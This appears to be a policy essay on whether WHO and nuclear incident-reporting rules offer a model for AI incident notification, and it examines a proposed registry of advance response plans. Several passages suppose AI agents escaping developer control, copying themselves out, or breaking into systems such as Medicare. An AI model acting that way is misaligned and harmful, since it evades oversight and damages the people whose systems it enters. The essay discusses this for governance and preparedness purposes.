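The WHO's director-general decides whether an event is a "public health emergency of international concern" after consulting the affected state. If they can't agree within 48 hours, the director-general decides under a set procedure with advice from an expert committee, so the state has no veto. The declaration allows the director-general to recommend measures, which are not binding and lapse after three months unless renewed.

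### COVID-19 against the clock

| Step | Limit | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| National assessment | 48 hours | A Wuhan doctor reported unusual pneumonia cases to local officials on 27 December 2019; national experts arrived on 31 December |
| Notice to the WHO | 24 hours after the assessment | The WHO found out on 31 December, from a public statement by Wuhan's health authority and an online alert |
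| Reply to the WHO's questions | 24 hours | The WHO asked on 1 January 2020; China replied on 3 January |
| Further details | "Timely, accurate and sufficiently detailed" | Chinese laboratories had the virus's genome by about 2 January; it became public on 11 January |
| Declaration of an emergency | None | 30 January, after the expert committee had split on 22 and 23 January |

China missed the early deadlines by days at most, and may have a technical defence for that, because the 48 hours start only when a report reaches the national level. A local official who withholds a report therefore delays the deadline. The reporting deadlines for AI developers have the same flaw, since they start when the company knows of an incident. The unofficial channel shortened the delay.

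China then held back the genome for over a week and did not publicly confirm that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January. No deadline applied to either disclosure. The Regulations are much stricter about when a state must send its first message than about the quality of later ones.

Most other governments were then slow to act on the warning they did get. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which the WHO set up at its members' request, reported in May 2021 that February 2020 was a lost month because most countries waited to see what would happen. It also found that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January, eight days before the WHO declared one. The panel thought the Regulations held the WHO back more than they helped it to act fast. It wanted the WHO to be able to publish information about a dangerous outbreak at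 once, without any government's approval, and to send investigators at short notice.

Notification was therefore only one of at least two failures. Governments also did very little for weeks after they received the emergency declaration.

### The amendments, and who refused them

The WHO's members adopted amendments to the rules in June 2024, and the WHO says the amended text has been current since 19 September 2025. Each state must now also name a national authority to coordinate how it carries out the rules. The amendments change "may" to "should" in two places where the text covers information sharing by states or the WHO. Neither change gives the WHO the power to publish or investigate that the Independent Panel had asked for.

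The amendments also create a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". Officiële Bekendmakingen's *Statuut van de Wereldgezondheidsorganisatie*, a Dutch government publication of the treaty text, defines this as an infectious disease that is spreading widely across several states, exceeding what their health systems can handle, causing substantial social or economic disruption, and requiring rapid coordinated action. For each of the first three conditions, a high risk is enough, so the director-general can act before hospitals fill up. The new committee on implementation can advise states but not punish them. Singapore's Centre for International Law (2024) expected the changes to raise countries' capacities gradually, but said the outcome remained to be seen.

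Eleven of the 196 parties rejected the amendments, according to a WHO statement in the Ugandan newspaper New Vision. They include the United States, Italy and Israel. The older rules still apply to them, and they can withdraw their rejections at any time.

The US health department, HHS, objected that the amendments widen the WHO's authority, use vague terms and do too little about political influence on the organisation, notably from China. The WHO's head, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, replied that the US rejection rested on "inaccuracies" and that American officials had taken an active part in the negotiations, Health Policy Watch reports. Tedros is more convincing on authority, because the WHO still cannot compel a state to do anything. The complaint about political influence is harder to dismiss after January 2020, but rejecting the amendments leaves the United States with rules that require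 even less of China. The rejection is also a bad sign for AI, because the country with most of the frontier developers refused a mild information-sharing duty that it had helped to write.

### Why governments report late

Fear of losing trade is the obvious reason for a state to delay reporting an outbreak. In November 2021 South African scientists identified the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus, and their government reported it quickly. Within days, Britain, the EU, the United States and others had restricted travel from southern Africa. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the country was being punished for its advanced science. The International Health Regulations let states add their own measures, and require a scientific justification if these delay travellers or goods for more than 24 hours, but the country that reported the outbreak receives no compensation.

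Governments can cite uncertainty as an excuse for delaying notification, often fairly. A cluster of pneumonia cases in winter usually has an ordinary cause. At Chernobyl, the available instruments could not measure radiation above a fairly low level, and the plant's managers reported that limit to Moscow as the true level.

They also had good reason to prefer the low figure. Local officials tend to suffer for reporting bad news well before anyone rewards them for it. In January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues, and the city reported no new cases for several days while its province held its annual political meetings. A national government can unknowingly break its duty to notify other states when local officials don't pass on what they know.

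Neither treaty punishes delay, and a simple model shows why that matters. Suppose an honest report costs a state 100 in lost trade and brings in 10 of foreign help. If the state stays silent, others find out anyway with probability *p*, and it then loses the same 100 plus a penalty *R*. The state expects to lose less by reporting when *p* × (100 + *R*) is more than 90.

| Chance that others find out | Penalty needed to make reporting cheaper |
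|---|---|
| 95% | None |
| 80% | More than 12.5 |
| 20% | More than 350 |

The figures are invented, and the model leaves out a lot, including that an outbreak does more damage the longer a government hides it. But it explains part of the difference between these regimes and AI. Radiation drifts over other countries' sensors and infected people get on planes, so governments can rarely hide an accident or outbreak for long. Nobody in Australia had noticed the Medicare break-in, which puts it near the bottom row. Fines would have to be very large to work on their own, so host authorities have at least as much to gain from improving detection and not punishing whoever reports first.

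### Mengesha's registry of advance plans

The situation in February 2020 resembles the problem that worries Mengesha. He argues that AI developers' safety policies concentrate on prevention, through tests, limits on use and conditions for release, and include very little about how organisations would act together if prevention failed. Each developer has internal triggers, but the other developers don't know what it would do if one were set off. In a crisis, people would be having the crucial conversations for the first time.

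He thinks this gap will persist without intervention, because preparing for a shared emergency benefits everyone a little, while the costs fall on the company that slows down or keeps staff on standby. Vagueness also preserves a company's bargaining power. He cites experiments in which players had to pool money to avoid a catastrophe. Cooperation collapsed when they did not know exactly where the danger point was, even though they understood the stakes and would have preferred to cooperate.

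His remedy is a Scenario Response Registry, which would work roughly like this:

1. An independent panel with rotating members writes a set of scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but then does nothing obvious.
2. Developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies each file an "if-then" plan for each scenario, with the threshold for acting, the action, and the money and staff set aside for it.
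3. A public authority compares the plans and looks for gaps, duplication and conflicts.
4. The participants rehearse, and the panel revises the scenarios after each exercise or real incident.

In the Kestrel case, the developer might plan to cut all its agents' internet access within an hour of confirming a break-in, while a hospital might be relying on a Kestrel model to help restore its systems. Someone reading both plans would notice the conflict in an afternoon.

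Companies with good plans could receive lighter supervision, access to public computing power or eligibility for government contracts. They might also post a bond, which they would lose if their trigger was met and they did nothing. Mengesha's minimum version requires only scenarios, willing participants, a body to review the plans and regular exercises, without any of these incentives.

An if-then plan can be conditional and transparent, as Mengesha wants, and still loosen precautions just when the danger is rising. He notes that under Anthropic's proposals, a developer may lower its safeguards if a competitor passes a capability threshold without them. A registry would at least let an authority see that one company's lapse could lead to another's.

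### Would the plans hold?

The pandemic record supports Mengesha's account of the problem better than his proposed solution. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index, which compares countries' readiness for epidemics, ranked the United States first and Britain second. Both then suffered badly from Covid-19. Britain had rehearsed its pandemic plan in 2016, but the plan was for influenza, and the public inquiry later concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Similarly, Switzerland had a detailed plan for Credit Suisse but chose a different course when the crisis came.

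Mengesha anticipates much of this, warning that scenarios may be too narrow, that organisations may file plans they can't or won't carry out, and that a full registry could create false confidence. He argues that coordinating imperfectly now is better than waiting for a perfect system. That seems right for the minimum version, which takes little effort. The exercises probably matter more than the filings, since the IAEA learns whether a contact point works by contacting it. An unrehearsed plan should count for very little, and certainly shouldn't earn a company lighter supervision.

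Registering response plans in advance could also discourage reporting. If every government had registered a plan to close its borders to any country that reported a new variant, South Africa would have known before reporting Omicron that it would face those closures. An AI registry could likewise deter developers from reporting an escape if the plans called for host states to suspend any model whose developer reported one. Plans should distinguish between a developer that promptly reports an escape and one that leaves others to discover it.

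#### Incidents without clear categories

Mengesha's own main doubt is that AI harms overlap, which makes them hard to categorize. In his example, a cyberattack that disables a biology laboratory's safety controls would fall under two agencies or neither. By contrast, a nuclear release is physical and measurable, and a disease usually has a cause that laboratories can identify.

The number of AI incidents makes sorting them harder. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025) reports that recorded incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024. The figures come from an OECD monitor that relies on news reports, so some of the increase is probably due to greater coverage. Most incidents need no foreign government's attention, but there are too many for any duty officer to read them all.

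But health officials faced a version of this problem and got round it by asking about consequences instead of trying to list the dangers. The same approach could work for AI with little adjustment. The Medicare break-in meets two of the health rule's four criteria, because it was unusual and the same cause could affect other countries, as the agents' contact with more than 100 organisations later showed. It doesn't meet the other two, because the damage was not serious and other states would probably not restrict the model. Meeting two criteria is enough that Australia would have had to report the break-in, although it falls short of the harm thresholds in California's law and probably in the EU's. States could apply this test without agreeing on whether the event was a cyberattack, a loss of control or a testing accident.

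The word "unusual" is the weak point. Epidemiologists can judge what is unusual against decades of records of normal winters, but nobody has such records for AI agents. At first, authorities would report too much and disagree about what to report, until they had built up a baseline.

#### Rivals that keep their plans secret

A crisis plan reveals what its author can detect, what it fears, and which systems it would switch off first. Neither the United States nor China will readily share that with the other. Mengesha accepts this and expects no global agreement in time. He would start with national registries, agreements between allies such as the United States and Britain, or single industries, using compatible formats so that they can be joined later. Sensitive plans could go only to the authority and to those who need them. The World Internet Conference's report instead proposes a system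 centred on the United Nations. The WHO, a UN agency, has nearly universal membership but no power to compel states. Membership that broad may still be worth having for a channel between rivals.

The 1986 Convention offers a narrower model that rivals have already accepted. If an accident happened, the Soviet Union would have to tell other states what and where it was, what radioactive material might cross the border, and which protective measures it was taking or planning outside the plant. It did not have to file its emergency plans in advance. The new US–China channel could begin with a similar promise from each government that, within 24 hours of learning that an AI agent from its country has entered a system in the other, it will send the few details needed to block the agent.
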